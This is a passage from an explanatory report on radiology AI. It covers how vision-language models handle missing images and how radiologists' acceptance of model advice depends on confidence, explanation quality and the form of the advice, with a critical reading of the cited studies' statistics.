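Declining to answer is most clearly appropriate when the image is missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested open models on questions about mammograms that included "none of the above" as an option. In some conditions, it replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or removed it. On questions about the BI-RADS category, InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" 75% to 100% of the time in these conditions. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photograph,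 and MedGemma never did.

Confidence in that option also varied. Qwen chose it with a confidence near 100 every time. When there was no image, InternVL chose it with a confidence near 0, so a filter that discards low-confidence answers would have discarded the right one.

### How readers respond to a model's advice

The effect of a model's suggestions depends on whether the doctor follows the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues studied this with ten readers and 100 chest cases on X-ray, CT, MRI or PET. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the results, which appeared in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026.

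Song and colleagues deliberately used one accurate adviser and one poor one. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right on 76% of the cases, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right on 27%. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with the whole improvement, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the newer model.

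The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Better-written explanations had an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting a wrong suggestion. If readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, that would raise the share to about 53%. Greater expertise had an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the 40% to about 26%. Better-written explanations also made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79).

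Good explanations helped readers when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, a benign-looking growth from the lining of the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with an explanation rated 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted it. In another, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of the five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five were right after reading the model's suggestion.

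High model confidence was the factor most strongly associated with readers taking good advice and rejecting bad advice (odds ratio 3.82). This fits a model whose confidence gives some indication of whether it is right, as GPT-5's did on the ultrasound quizzes. The result would probably not hold for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence on those quizzes was no better than chance at identifying its right answers. The effect of confidence was weaker among experts, who presumably relied more on their own reading.

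The form of the explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different forms.

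| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 65% (80% with the right one on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists followed correct advice most often when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list narrows radiologists' attention to the diagnoses on it, while step-by-step reasoning lets them check the logic.

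The advice differed in accuracy as well as form. On 20 cases, GPT-4 was right on 16 with step-by-step reasoning and on 13 with the top answer of its list. Radiologists who copied the advice would have scored 15 points higher with the reasoning than with the list. The actual difference was 9.7 points, so more accurate advice could explain all of it. Copying would give the reasoning a 5-point lead over the single diagnosis, less than the actual lead of 7.2 points, but with about 25 radiologists in each group, the margin of error on the actual lead is at least 6 points.

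The findings about wrong advice are even weaker. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step group, five in the single-diagnosis group and seven in the list group, so the groups were not responding to the same errors. The cases also come from a public quiz, on which GPT-4's accuracy of 65% to 80% was far above the 23% that GPT-4o reached on ordinary scans in Aachen. Radiologists who receive wrong advice on most scans may learn to ignore it, or may make many more errors by following it than this experiment could show.
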